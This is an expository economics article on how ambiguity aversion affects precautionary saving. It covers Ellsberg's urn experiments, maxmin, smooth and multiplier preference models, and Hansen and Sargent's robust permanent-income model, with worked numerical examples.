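# Saving, Insurance and Reserves under Ambiguity Aversion and Robust Control

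## Risk, ambiguity and the ordinary reason to save

Precautionary saving is the extra amount people save because their future income is uncertain, beyond what they would save if they were sure of the same average income. The standard account, which dates from around 1970, assumes that savers act on a single set of probabilities. Often no such set is available, as when a household's trade is changing, a bank is in the first week of a panic, or a government fears capital flight. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from "risk", where people can put numbers on the probabilities.

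Most people seem to dislike ambiguity, which might lead them to save more, insure more and hold larger reserves. The same might be true of AI agents designed to distrust their own models. Whether ambiguity aversion has these effects depends on what exactly "disliking ambiguity" means and on why anyone saves against uncertainty.

### Ellsberg's urns

For forty years it was unclear whether Knight's distinction affected behaviour. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms acts as though they assigned a probability to every event, so all uncertainty is risk for them. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described bets on which reasonable people break the axioms and are content to keep breaking them after thinking it over.

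One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 by drawing it. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known ratio, whether they are betting on red or black. No probabilities fit this pattern, because preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, preferring it for black implies the same of black, and the two chances must add up to one.

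A version with a single urn shows which axiom fails. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Within each pair, both bets pay the same if yellow is drawn, so by Savage's "sure-thing principle" yellow should not affect the ranking. It does affect it, because adding yellow to the black bet replaces unknown odds with a known two-in-three chance.

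Ellsberg collected these answers informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman had similar results, as have many later experiments. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu stuck to the axioms, but Savage violated them when Ellsberg tried the bets on him. Letting people see a small balanced sample from the unknown urn made them only slightly less reluctant to draw from it. Ellsberg concluded that people consider the size of the prize, its likelihood, and the quality of their information about that likelihood: how much there is, how reliable it is, and how far the sources agree. He called this last factor ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for known odds over unknown ones when the average odds are the same.

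### Why a risky income raises saving

The ordinary reason to save needs no ambiguity at all. Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, use about the simplest version possible. A consumer has income w today and w + ε tomorrow, where ε is a random shock that averages zero. The interest rate is zero and the consumer is not impatient. She picks saving s to maximise

u(w − s) + E u(w + ε + s),

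where u is her utility function, increasing and concave, and E is the average over the shock. At the best s, the utility lost by giving up one more unit today equals the utility she expects to gain from it tomorrow:

u′(w − s) = E u′(w + ε + s).

Without a shock, s = 0 solves this equation. With a shock, the solution depends on the shape of marginal utility u′. If u′ is convex (u‴ > 0), a bad draw raises the value of an extra unit of consumption by more than an equally large good draw lowers it. The right-hand side then exceeds the left at s = 0, so the saver increases s until the two sides are equal.

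Suppose income is 10 today and either 5 or 15 tomorrow, with equal odds, and utility is logarithmic, so that u′(c) = 1/c. If she saves nothing, marginal utility is 1/10 = 0.10 today and averages about 0.13 tomorrow, the mean of 1/5 and 1/15. So she saves, and the condition above gives s ≈ 1.12. Now suppose her utility is quadratic, c − c²/40. She still dislikes the gamble (expected utility is 6.875, against 7.5 for a sure 10), but marginal utility is now the straight line 1 − c/20. It equals 0.75 after the bad draw and 0.25 after the good one. The average is 0.50, the same as at a sure 10, so the risk does not make an extra unit tomorrow more valuable, and she saves nothing.

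Risk aversion alone is not enough to produce precautionary saving, as Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo had recognized by 1970. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named the sensitivity of a choice to risk "prudence", distinguishing it from dislike of the risk, and measured it by −u‴/u″, just as −u″/u′ measures risk aversion. Replacing u with −u′ in any theorem about risk aversion gives a theorem about precautionary saving.

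Kimball's precautionary premium is the certain loss of income that would have the same effect on saving as the risk. For a small risk it is roughly half the variance times prudence. In the logarithmic example, prudence at 10 is 0.2 and the variance is 25, which gives a premium of 2.5. The approximation is exact here, since marginal utility at a sure 7.5 equals expected marginal utility under the risk, about 0.13. The consumer would pay less than the premium, about 1.34, to remove the risk. The quadratic consumer would also pay to remove the risk, but her precautionary premium is zero. Kimball also proved that a consumer who is more prudent than another at every level of wealth has a larger precautionary premium for every risk, large or small.

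The analysis so far uses one probability distribution for ε. A consumer who has several candidate distributions but still maximises expected utility averages them into one, and saves as much as she would if she knew that average to be the true distribution. Ambiguity itself can affect saving only if preferences depart from expected utility.

### Three models of ambiguity aversion

The main proposals can be compared using a single bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn contains 100 balls, of which either 25 or 75 are red, and the decision-maker thinks the two cases equally likely. The average chance of winning is therefore one half. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximiser values the bet at 0.50, the same as a bet on a fair coin. In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich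 (2012) use the same odds to define an ambiguity-averse person as one who prefers the coin.

The oldest of the three models is maxmin expected utility, from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989. The decision-maker holds a set C of probability distributions and judges each option f by the least favourable:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P u(f).

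If C runs from 25 red balls to 75, the bet on red is worth 0.25. The bet on black is also worth 0.25, because its least favourable urn has 75 red balls. Maxmin takes the worst case over probabilities; a worst case over outcomes would not explain Ellsberg's bets, since every one of them can pay nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms. The most important one concerns hedging, and under it a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either bet alone. Suppose the decision-maker tosses a fair coin to choose a colour. Her chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so the value of playing rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

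Maxmin is easy to use, but it has an awkward feature. If an economist enlarges C, the change could stand for a murkier situation or for a more fearful person, and nothing in the formula separates the two. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate them. Their decision-maker attaches a weight μ to each candidate distribution π and ranks options by

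V(f) = E_μ φ(E_π u(f)).

She calculates expected utility under each distribution, applies φ to each result, and then averages. The curvature of u represents her attitude to risk, μ her beliefs, and the curvature of φ her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes having her expected utility depend on which distribution is true. In an early draft, Klibanoff and colleagues note that, for a given set of distributions, maxmin is the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

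In the urn bet, the two expected utilities are 0.25 and 0.75. If φ is the natural logarithm, the bet is worth the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43, when converted back into utility. For small changes in her position, she behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who has reweighted each distribution in proportion to the slope of φ at its expected utility. The slopes here are 4 and 4/3, so the weight on the bad urn rises from the one half she believed to three quarters.

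Epstein (2010) used Ellsberg-style thought experiments to argue that the model's axioms are problematic, and with them the claim that it separates ambiguity from attitude toward ambiguity. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that the model handles the examples without difficulty. Part of the concern is that the original axioms rely on preferences over bets about which distribution is the right one, and such bets are hard to observe. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, have since derived the same formula from preferences over ordinary bets.

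Multiplier preferences come from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who took the idea from robust control, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that still work when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the formula as

V(f) = min over p of [ E_p u(f) + θ R(p‖q) ].

The approximating model q is the decision-maker's best single guess. She also considers every other distribution p, but with a penalty that grows with its distance from q, measured by relative entropy, R(p‖q) = E_p log(p/q). This is zero when p equals q and infinite when p gives a positive probability to an event that q rules out, so she never guards against such events. The parameter θ scales the penalty. A high θ means she trusts q, and as θ tends to infinity she maximises expected utility under q. When θ is low, she fears that q is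 badly wrong. The distribution that solves the minimisation is the worst-case model, which multiplies the probability of each outcome under q by exp(−u/θ) and rescales so that the total is one.

In the urn bet, the probability of red is 0.50 under q and 0.27 under the worst-case model with θ = 1. Adding the entropy penalty of 0.11 makes the bet worth 0.38. This calculation assumes that the decision-maker doubts the probabilities of the draw itself. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, also consider a decision-maker who trusts each candidate model and doubts only the weights she has put on them, so the penalty applies to the weights. With the same parameter value, the bad urn's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the bet is worth 0.47.

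| Rule | Chance of winning after reweighting | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maxmin, 25 to 75 red balls | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smooth, φ = ln | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Multiplier, doubt about the draw, θ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Multiplier, doubt about the weights, θ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The ranking of the rows means little, because a different φ or θ would reorder them. In principle, experiments can measure the parameters. Strzalecki shows that the sure sum a person would accept in place of the known-urn bet reveals the curvature of u, and the corresponding sum for the unknown urn then reveals θ.

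### How the models are related

Strzalecki also proved that multiplier preferences rank options in the same order as the average of φ(u) under q, where φ(u) = −exp(−u/θ). They therefore behave like a smooth model with constant absolute ambiguity aversion, because the measure of ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, equals 1/θ at every level of utility. With the logarithm used above, ambiguity aversion instead weakens as expected utility rises.

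Ambiguity lowers the urn bet's value to the logarithmic decision-maker by 0.07, from its average of 0.50. If she were one unit of utility better off whether she won or lost, the reduction would be only 0.02. For the multiplier decision-maker who doubts her weights, the reduction is 0.03 in both cases. This difference will matter for saving, because anyone who saves makes her future self better off.

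Ambiguity aversion is distinct from risk aversion, but the two can lead to the same choices. If the only bets on offer have unknown odds, a multiplier decision-maker chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with a more concave utility function would. To tell them apart, we must also observe choices among bets with known odds. The same difficulty arises again with Hansen and Sargent's robust consumer.

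In general, though, ambiguity aversion differs from greater risk aversion. Alary and colleagues describe risk aversion as a dislike of spread in the payoffs and ambiguity aversion as a dislike of spread in the probabilities. Someone with no risk aversion, who would pay the full $50 for the fair-coin bet, may still pay less for the urn. The two also affect behaviour differently. When an investor divides her money between one safe and one risky asset, more risk aversion always means she holds less of the risky one, but Christian Gollier found that more ambiguity aversion can lead her to hold more of it. This can happen because an ambiguity-averse person acts like an expected-utility maximiser with more pessimistic beliefs, which do not always move a choice in the same direction as greater risk aversion.

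The reweighting puts more weight on distributions with low expected utility, but saving depends on expected marginal utility, which need not be high under those distributions. Suppose the candidate distributions for tomorrow's income all have the same average and differ only in how spread out they are. A consumer with quadratic utility finds the more spread-out ones worse, and will give them extra weight if she is ambiguity averse, but a unit saved is worth the same to her under all of them. Osaki and Schlesinger find that ambiguity aversion can raise or lower saving, so the effect has to be worked out case by case.

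## Saving in two periods when income probabilities are unknown

A consumer earns 100 this year and will earn either 150 or 50 next year. Her utility is logarithmic, savings earn no interest, and she is not impatient. All she knows about the chance p of the bad year is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. For any given p, the best amount to save, s, solves

1/(100 − s) = (1 − p)/(150 + s) + p/(50 + s).

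If she settles on p = 0.5, the middle of the range, she saves about 11.2. A maxmin consumer judges every level of saving by the least favourable p, which is always 0.7, because an income of 50 is worse than 150 however much she has saved. She therefore saves about 17.6, the same as someone who is sure that p is 0.7.

More than half of that 17.6 comes from expecting a lower income. At p = 0.7 next year's income averages 80 instead of 100, and a consumer who was sure of getting 80 would save 10 to even out the two years. The other 7.6 is a response to risk, which is less than the 11.2 she saves at even odds. The variance of income is a little lower at p = 0.7 (2,100 against 2,500), and the bad outcome is now 30 below the average instead of 50. The whole increase in saving from 11.2 to 17.6 is therefore due to the lower expected income. A consumer with quadratic utility, who does not respond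 to risk, would save nothing at even odds and 10 under maxmin.

How much of this saving is precautionary depends on which probabilities we use to calculate the consumer's average income. For an observer who believes the odds are even, the average is 100, and someone certain to receive 100 would save nothing, so all 17.6 is precautionary. If we use the probabilities she acts on instead, the precautionary part is 7.6.

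When the candidate distributions have the same mean, by contrast, all of the extra saving under maxmin is a response to risk. Suppose next year's income is 100 plus or minus some amount, with equal chances, and she does not know whether the amount is 30 or 70. If she gives the two cases equal weight and maximises expected utility, she saves 14.4. Under maxmin she plans as if the amount were 70 and saves 20.4. The quadratic consumer saves nothing under either rule.

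It is easy to confuse adding ambiguity, increasing it, and making the consumer more averse to it. Replacing known even odds with a range around them adds ambiguity and raises maxmin saving from 11.2 to 17.6. Widening the range to 0.2–0.8 increases the ambiguity and raises saving again, to 20.3. The third change holds the ambiguity fixed and makes the consumer more averse to it. In the maxmin model, this is indistinguishable from widening the range, so the smooth ambiguity model is better for separating the two.

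### Two effects in the smooth model

Osaki and Schlesinger give their consumer a list of candidate distributions for the income shock, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, with weights q₁, q₂ and so on. Write Uᵢ(s) = E u(w + εᵢ + s) for next year's expected utility under candidate i. She chooses s to maximise

u(w − s) + φ⁻¹( Σ qᵢ φ(Uᵢ(s)) ).

The φ⁻¹ converts the φ-average back into ordinary utility, so that she can add it to this year's. This is the certainty-equivalent form of the model, and it matters a good deal below. The condition for the best s is

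u′(w − s) = Λ × Σ q̂ᵢ E u′(w + εᵢ + s),

where

q̂ᵢ = qᵢ φ′(Uᵢ) / Σ qⱼ φ′(Uⱼ) and Λ = Σ qⱼ φ′(Uⱼ) / φ′( φ⁻¹( Σ qⱼ φ(Uⱼ) ) ).

When φ is linear, q̂ equals q, Λ equals 1, and the condition reduces to the ordinary one. Otherwise ambiguity aversion changes saving through both q̂ and Λ. The weights q̂ put more weight than q on distributions with low expected utility, where φ is steeper. This raises saving if an extra unit of income is also worth most under those distributions.

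The factor Λ multiplies the value of everything that happens next year. Osaki and Schlesinger call this a "timing of uncertainty" effect, and it works like a change in patience. Adding a little utility to next year under every candidate distribution raises her valuation of next year by Λ times that amount. If ambiguity bothers her less when she is better off (decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion), the addition also shrinks the discount she applies for ambiguity, so Λ is above 1. If her aversion is constant, the discount stays the same and Λ is exactly 1, and if it is increasing, the discount grows and Λ is below 1. With expected utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, as in the urn bet, and φ = ln, the average slope of φ is 2.67 and the slope at the certainty equivalent is 2.31, so Λ, their ratio, is about 1.15.

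Maxmin and multiplier preferences both have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, so neither captures this timing effect. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, consider this a shortcoming, citing a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido in which roughly 40% of subjects showed constant absolute ambiguity aversion and another 40% showed decreasing aversion. For most people, then, the timing effect seems either to be absent or to increase saving. Increasing aversion, which produces the theory's surprising results, is probably unusual.

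### Quadratic utility isolates the timing effect

With quadratic utility and candidate distributions that all have the same mean, reweighting does not affect saving. The condition reduces to u′(w − s) = Λ u′(w + s), so the sign of saving depends only on whether Λ is above or below 1. This gives Osaki and Schlesinger's result that saving is positive under decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, zero under constant, and negative under increasing.

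Suppose the quadratic consumer from the previous section, with u = c − c²/40 and an income of 10, faces a shock next year of either ±3 or ±7, with equal weight on the two cases. Her expected utilities are 7.275 and 6.275 if she saves nothing. With φ = ln, Λ is 1.003 and she saves only 0.014. With a much more curved φ that has decreasing ambiguity aversion, such as −z⁻⁹, she saves 0.11. With any exponential φ, she saves nothing. With φ(z) = −(10 − z)³, whose ambiguity aversion 2/(10 − z) rises with z, Λ is 0.98 and she borrows about 0.11.

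These amounts are small, given that ordinary risk of a similar size leads a consumer with logarithmic utility to save more than a tenth of her income. They depend on the numbers chosen, but the timing effect alone does not look like a strong reason to save.

### Why two convex marginal functions are not enough

Under expected utility, convex u′ guarantees precautionary saving. Under ambiguity, convex u′ and convex φ′ together do not guarantee it, as the last example shows. The derivative of −(10 − z)³ is 3(10 − z)², which is convex, yet the consumer borrows. The consumer would still borrow if u′ were made very slightly convex, because the optimum moves smoothly with preferences.

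Convex φ′ does not guarantee that Λ > 1. It raises the average slope of φ above the slope at the average expected utility, but the denominator of Λ is the slope at the certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent is lower than the average, so φ is steeper there. Osaki and Schlesinger express this with two premiums, both measured in utility. The first is the sure loss that an ambiguity-averse person would accept to remove the ambiguity. The second is the sure loss that would have the same effect on the average slope as the ambiguity does. Convex φ′ makes the second premium positive, but Λ > 1 requires it to be larger than the first, a condition equivalent to decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion.

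In *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, Berger (2014) uses "ambiguity prudence" for a property of preferences that increases saving when second-period wealth becomes ambiguous. In a companion paper, *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, Berger (2014) identifies this property as non-increasing absolute ambiguity aversion, which is a stronger condition than φ‴ > 0. But Osaki and Schlesinger follow Baillon in applying the term to φ‴ > 0 alone. Here it has Berger's meaning.

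Increasing aversion does not always reduce saving, because the two effects can oppose each other. Osaki and Schlesinger give an example with exponential utility, u(c) = −exp(−ac), and φ(z) = −z², where z is always negative. Let xᵢ be the average of exp(−a(w + εᵢ + s)) under candidate i. An expected-utility maximiser values next year at minus the mean of the xᵢ, while the ambiguity-averse consumer values it at minus their root mean square. The root mean square is larger than the mean, and saving shrinks both in the same proportion. The ambiguity-averse consumer therefore gains more from each unit saved, and she saves more than the expected-utility maximiser even though Λ is below 1.

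The answer changes again if the consumer drops the certainty-equivalent form, applies φ to each year separately and maximises φ(u(w − s)) + Σ qᵢ φ(Uᵢ(s)). Convex u′ and convex φ′ are then sufficient, because the comparison is with the slope of φ at this year's utility rather than at next year's certainty equivalent. But this version can, oddly, make a consumer save when she faces no ambiguity and her utility gives her no reason to respond to risk. Suppose the quadratic consumer faces a single known risk of ±5, with φ = ln. If she saves nothing, an extra unit is worth 0.5/7.5 = 0.067 this year and 0.5/6.875 = 0.073 next year, so she saves about 0.26. Osaki and Schlesinger regard this as undesirable and prefer the certainty-equivalent form, which gives zero saving here.

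### When the worse distribution gives less reason to save

So far, the candidate distributions with low expected utility have had high expected marginal utility, or at least no lower than the others. This holds, for example, if the worse distribution shifts income down, or spreads it out while u′ is convex. Osaki and Schlesinger assume that stochastic dominance of some order ranks the distributions and that the derivatives of u have suitable signs. Adding ambiguity then raises saving under decreasing or constant absolute ambiguity aversion, but may raise or lower it under increasing aversion.

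Without such a ranking, even maxmin can lower saving. For example, the logarithmic consumer with an income of 100 might face two possible distributions of next year's income. One gives her 80 for sure, and the other gives her 40 or 200 with equal chances. The sure 80 has the lower expected utility (4.38 against 4.49), but the gamble has the higher expected marginal utility (0.015 against 0.0125) because it might leave her with only 40. A consumer who gives the two distributions equal weight and maximises expected utility saves 12.2. The maxmin consumer plans for 80 and saves 10. A smooth consumer with the exponential φ of multiplier preferences and θ = 0.2 saves 11.6. Ambiguity aversion lowers saving here because it puts more weight on the sure 80 and therefore less on the chance of getting only 40.

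Kajii and Xue (2016), in *Precautionary saving with changing income ambiguity*, state the missing requirement as a condition they call risk comonotonicity, which says that expected utility and expected marginal utility must move in opposite directions from one candidate distribution to the next. They show that if the condition fails for some pair of distributions, there are an increasing, concave φ with convex derivative, a current income and a less ambiguous starting point such that more ambiguity lowers saving.

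Some utility functions satisfy the condition whatever the distributions are. With exponential utility, u′ is always −a times u, so a distribution with lower expected utility must have higher expected marginal utility. With linear utility, u′ is constant, so reweighting has no effect and only Λ is left. Berger can therefore prove, without ranking the distributions, that adding ambiguity raises saving when φ has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion and u is exponential or linear. With logarithmic utility the condition can fail, as the example shows.

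### More ambiguity and more aversion

Adding ambiguity is the simplest of the three comparisons, because the starting point is an ordinary expected-utility problem. To define an increase in ambiguity, Kajii and Xue imagine a signal that determines which candidate distribution applies. The consumer must save before she sees it. The overall distribution of income stays fixed, and ambiguity increases as the signal becomes more informative. At one extreme, the signal reveals nothing, so all the candidates are the same and she faces pure risk. At the other, it reveals next year's income exactly, so each candidate puts all its probability on a single income.

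We can apply this whole scale to the first example, where income is 150 or 50. The overall chance of the bad year stays at one half while the two candidate values of p move apart. The table gives saving in the certainty-equivalent form, and its two middle rows use an exponential φ.

| Preferences | p is 0.5 | p is 0.3 or 0.7 | p is 0.2 or 0.8 | p is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
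| Exponential φ, θ = 1 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Exponential φ, θ = 0.2 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 24.7 |
| Maxmin | 11.2 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 25.0 |

Ambiguity increases across each row, and aversion to it increases down each column. The values rise in both directions, but this example favors that result because the bad distribution is clearly worse and Λ is 1 throughout.

Osaki and Schlesinger give a general proof for the move down a column. If two consumers share the same u and the same beliefs, both have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, and stochastic dominance ranks the distributions, the more ambiguity-averse consumer saves more. She puts more weight on the bad distributions, and no timing effect interferes. The result requires both consumers to have constant aversion. In the quadratic example, the consumer with an exponential φ and θ = 1 is several times more ambiguity averse than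 the one with φ = ln, yet she saves nothing and the other saves a little.

In the last column of the table, the consumer doubts the draw itself. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, prove that in a two-period problem of this kind saving rises with risk sensitivity, which is 1/θ in the notation used here. The rise is strict whenever the less sensitive household saves a positive amount. Saving rises because the worst-case model always shifts probability toward low consumption, where savings are most valuable. With θ = 1, the probability of the bad year rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Over longer horizons, persistent income can reverse the result.

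A general result for moves across a row is harder to get. Kajii and Xue prove that more ambiguity raises saving if risk comonotonicity holds and both u′ and φ′ are convex, but they apply φ without the certainty-equivalent conversion. With the conversion, the denominator of Λ cancels when the starting point has no ambiguity but not when both situations are ambiguous, and they doubt that an equally simple result exists in the second case.

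Peter (2019), in *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity*, avoids part of the difficulty by defining utility jointly over consumption in both years. Introducing ambiguity then raises saving, as does greater ambiguity aversion, with no restrictions on the higher derivatives of φ, not even that φ′ be convex. For an increase in perceived ambiguity to raise saving, relative prudence in ambiguity preferences, −zφ‴/φ″, must still be no greater than 2, which is its exact value for logarithmic φ. This condition sets a maximum on how prudent φ can be, whereas Berger's ambiguity prudence sets a minimum. The two conditions do not contradict each other, because they apply to different questions and utility functions, but they do mean that greater prudence about ambiguity does not always increase saving.

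### Separating risk, ambiguity and timing

In Osaki and Schlesinger's model, the function u describes both how the consumer feels about risk and how much she minds consuming more in one year than in the other. Suen (2022), in *Precautionary Saving Behaviour under Ambiguity*, uses a separate function for each attitude. The consumer first uses u to turn each candidate distribution into a certainty equivalent, the sure consumption she would accept in its place. Because she does not know which candidate is right, these certainty equivalents are themselves uncertain, and a second function, v, describes her attitude to that uncertainty. A third function, V, describes her willingness to shift consumption between years. Osaki and Schlesinger's φ is v applied to the inverse of u, so she is ambiguity averse exactly when v is more concave than u.

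Suen compares saving when income is certain and equal to the overall average, when it is risky with known odds, and when it is ambiguous. The change in saving from the first case to the second is ordinary prudence, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of ambiguity. Many results concern only the total change from the first case to the third, which Suen calls mixed prudence. This can be positive even if ambiguity itself lowers saving. For example, the consumer who might get a sure 80 or a gamble on 40 and 200 has an average income of 100. She would save nothing if she were sure of 100, 12.2 with known odds, and 10 under maxmin.

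This explains why some of Suen's conditions are much weaker than the ones above. If u and v both have decreasing absolute risk aversion and meet a further curvature condition, which makes the optimum unique, an ambiguous income leads to at least as much saving as a sure one. This holds even for people who like ambiguity. To show that ambiguous income also leads to at least as much saving as known odds, Suen again needs decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion and a ranking of the distributions, and also assumes that V is at least as concave as u. If u is exponential and the consumer is ambiguity-averse, the ranking is unnecessary, and the weaker condition that v has decreasing absolute risk aversion can replace decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion.

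Separating the functions also produces saving where the ordinary theory has none. Let u be linear, so that the consumer is indifferent to risk, and let v and V be logarithmic. In the first example, average income is 120 if p = 0.3 and 80 if p = 0.7. She saves about 2.0, as an ordinary consumer with logarithmic utility would if income were equally likely to be 120 or 80. She saves only because she does not know the average, since the spread of income under either distribution does not matter to her.

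The result for the quadratic consumer also differs. Suen finds that she saves a strictly positive amount if V is at least as concave as v, v is strictly more concave than u, and v′ is convex. Her attitude to timing explains this saving. Ambiguity lowers the sure consumption she would accept in place of next year's uncertain consumption, and the more concave V is, the more she wants to make up for this by moving consumption to next year. In the standard smooth model V is the same function as u, so her aversion to risk limits this motive. An ambiguity-averse consumer's v is more concave than u, so in that model V is never as concave as v and the condition fails.

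## The robust permanent-income model

In the two-period examples, a consumer with quadratic utility and constant ambiguity aversion saved nothing extra when she knew the average of next year's income but not its spread. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, gave the same kind of consumer a reason to save by letting her doubt the average too. They also proved that this doubt cannot be detected from data on consumption and saving alone, because a more patient consumer who trusts her model would behave identically.

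### An opponent who shifts average income

The consumer has an approximating model of her income. She wants a plan that will still work reasonably well if the model is somewhat wrong, so she imagines an opponent who changes the income process to hurt her and incurs a penalty for each change. Hansen and colleagues open their paper with Descartes's supposition that a powerful, malignant being is bent on deceiving him. The consumer uses the imagined opponent only to find the plan and does not believe that one exists.

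Suppose income shocks follow a normal distribution. The opponent can move the mean of a shock by v standard deviations, for a penalty of θv². The relative entropy of this shift is v²/2, so this penalty gives the multiplier preferences described earlier, apart from a factor of two in the scale of θ. This literature usually reports σ = −1/θ, which is zero for a consumer who trusts her model and becomes more negative as her doubt grows.

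Suppose the quadratic consumer earns 10 this year and expects to earn 10 next year. Her utility from consuming c is −(c − 20)², which peaks at her "bliss point" of 20. Next year's income has a standard deviation of 5, and θ is 512.5. The opponent then does best to lower the mean of that income by a tenth of a standard deviation, to 9.5. The consumer saves 0.25 and plans to consume 9.75 in both years. If she trusted her model, she would save nothing.

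This is consistent with the two-period result of zero extra saving, because only the spread of income was in doubt there. A lower mean income makes an extra unit of consumption worth more to her, because marginal utility falls as consumption rises, whether or not marginal utility is convex.

The amount of risk now matters as well. The opponent's penalty depends on how far he shifts the mean relative to the standard deviation, so he can shift a volatile income further for the same penalty. If the standard deviation in the example is 10 instead of 5, he lowers the mean to 7.84 and she saves 1.08. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, describe this as a form of precautionary saving that depends on the variance of income but does not require convex marginal utility. As in the two-period case, how much of this saving counts as precautionary depends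 on whose probabilities we use.

### From two periods to many

In the permanent-income model, people consume what their total resources can sustain, whatever they earn this year. Robert Hall's 1978 version has a consumer with quadratic utility who lives forever, discounts the future by a factor β each period, and borrows or lends at a gross interest rate R. If βR = 1, she consumes the constant amount that her wealth and expected future income could finance. She changes this amount only when she gets news about her income, so her consumption follows a random walk.

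A convenient calibration comes from QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, one of several free online lectures that reproduce the model in code. The discount factor is 0.95, so R is 1.0526. Income has a permanent component, whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, and a transitory component, whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.30. The consumer spends all of a permanent gain each period, but only 5% of a transitory one, roughly the interest on it. The variance of changes in her consumption is therefore

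α² = 0.15² + (0.05 × 0.30)² = 0.022725.

Permanent shocks account for 99% of this variance, even though the transitory shocks are twice as large.

The doubting consumer chooses her consumption c, and the opponent chooses the shifts v, in the problem

max over c, min over v of E Σ βᵗ [ −(cₜ − b)² + βθ vₜ₊₁² ],

where b is the bliss point and E averages over the shocks as the opponent has shifted them. The original model also includes capital and habits.

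Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that we can split her decision into two steps. First, she works out how much to consume for a given forecast of income, as an ordinary permanent-income consumer would. Second, she makes the forecast using the worst-case model instead of the approximating one. Since the first step is unchanged, she still responds equally to an extra unit of financial wealth and an extra unit of pessimistically expected lifetime income. In models where saving comes from convex marginal utility, these two responses usually differ.

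### Doubt offset by impatience

The first equivalence theorem gives the discount factor at which a consumer who doubts her model would choose the same plan as one who trusts it and has βR = 1.

Write μ = b − c for the shortfall of consumption from bliss. Marginal utility is proportional to μ. Under the approximating model and the benchmark plan, next period's shortfall is μ + αw, where w is a standard normal shock, so on average the shortfall stays the same. If the opponent shifts the mean of w by v, the expected shortfall becomes μ + αv. Along this plan, a shortfall of μ costs the consumer μ²/(1 − β) over her lifetime, net of the opponent's penalties and apart from a constant. The opponent therefore picks v to maximise

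(μ + αv)²/(1 − β) − θv².

The solution multiplies the expected shortfall by

ζ = 1 / [1 + σα²/(1 − β)],

which is greater than 1 when σ is negative. Under the worst-case model, then, she expects to fall further and further below her bliss point. With a discount factor of β she would save more than the benchmark plan allows. She is content with the plan only if she discounts the future more heavily, so that β̂Rζ = 1. This gives the first theorem's formula:

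β̂(σ) = β/ζ = β + σα²β/(1 − β).

For any σ between zero and a lower limit, a doubting consumer with discount factor β̂(σ) consumes and saves exactly as a trusting consumer with discount factor β does.

With σ = −0.066, ζ is 1.0309 and β̂ is 0.9215. If the consumer is one unit below bliss, the opponent shifts the mean of her next shock by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which lowers her expected consumption by 0.031. This effect compounds, so the shortfall she plans against grows to 1.84 units after 20 periods.

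### Doubt that acts like patience

Doubt makes consumers save more, so a doubting consumer must be less patient than a trusting one to choose the same plan. People often sum up the first theorem by saying that robustness is equivalent to a lower discount factor, which is easy to misread as a claim that doubt reduces saving.

The second theorem leaves her patience alone. It takes a doubting consumer whose discount factor β satisfies βR = 1 and finds the trusting consumer who saves as much as she does. That consumer is more patient, with a discount factor of

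β̃(σ) = β(1 + β) / [2(1 + σα²)] × [1 + √(1 − 4β(1 + σα²)/(1 + β)²)].

In this formula, α² is the variance of consumption changes under the doubting consumer's own plan (QuantEcon, *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*). This variance is larger than in the benchmark because she reacts more strongly to news about her resources.

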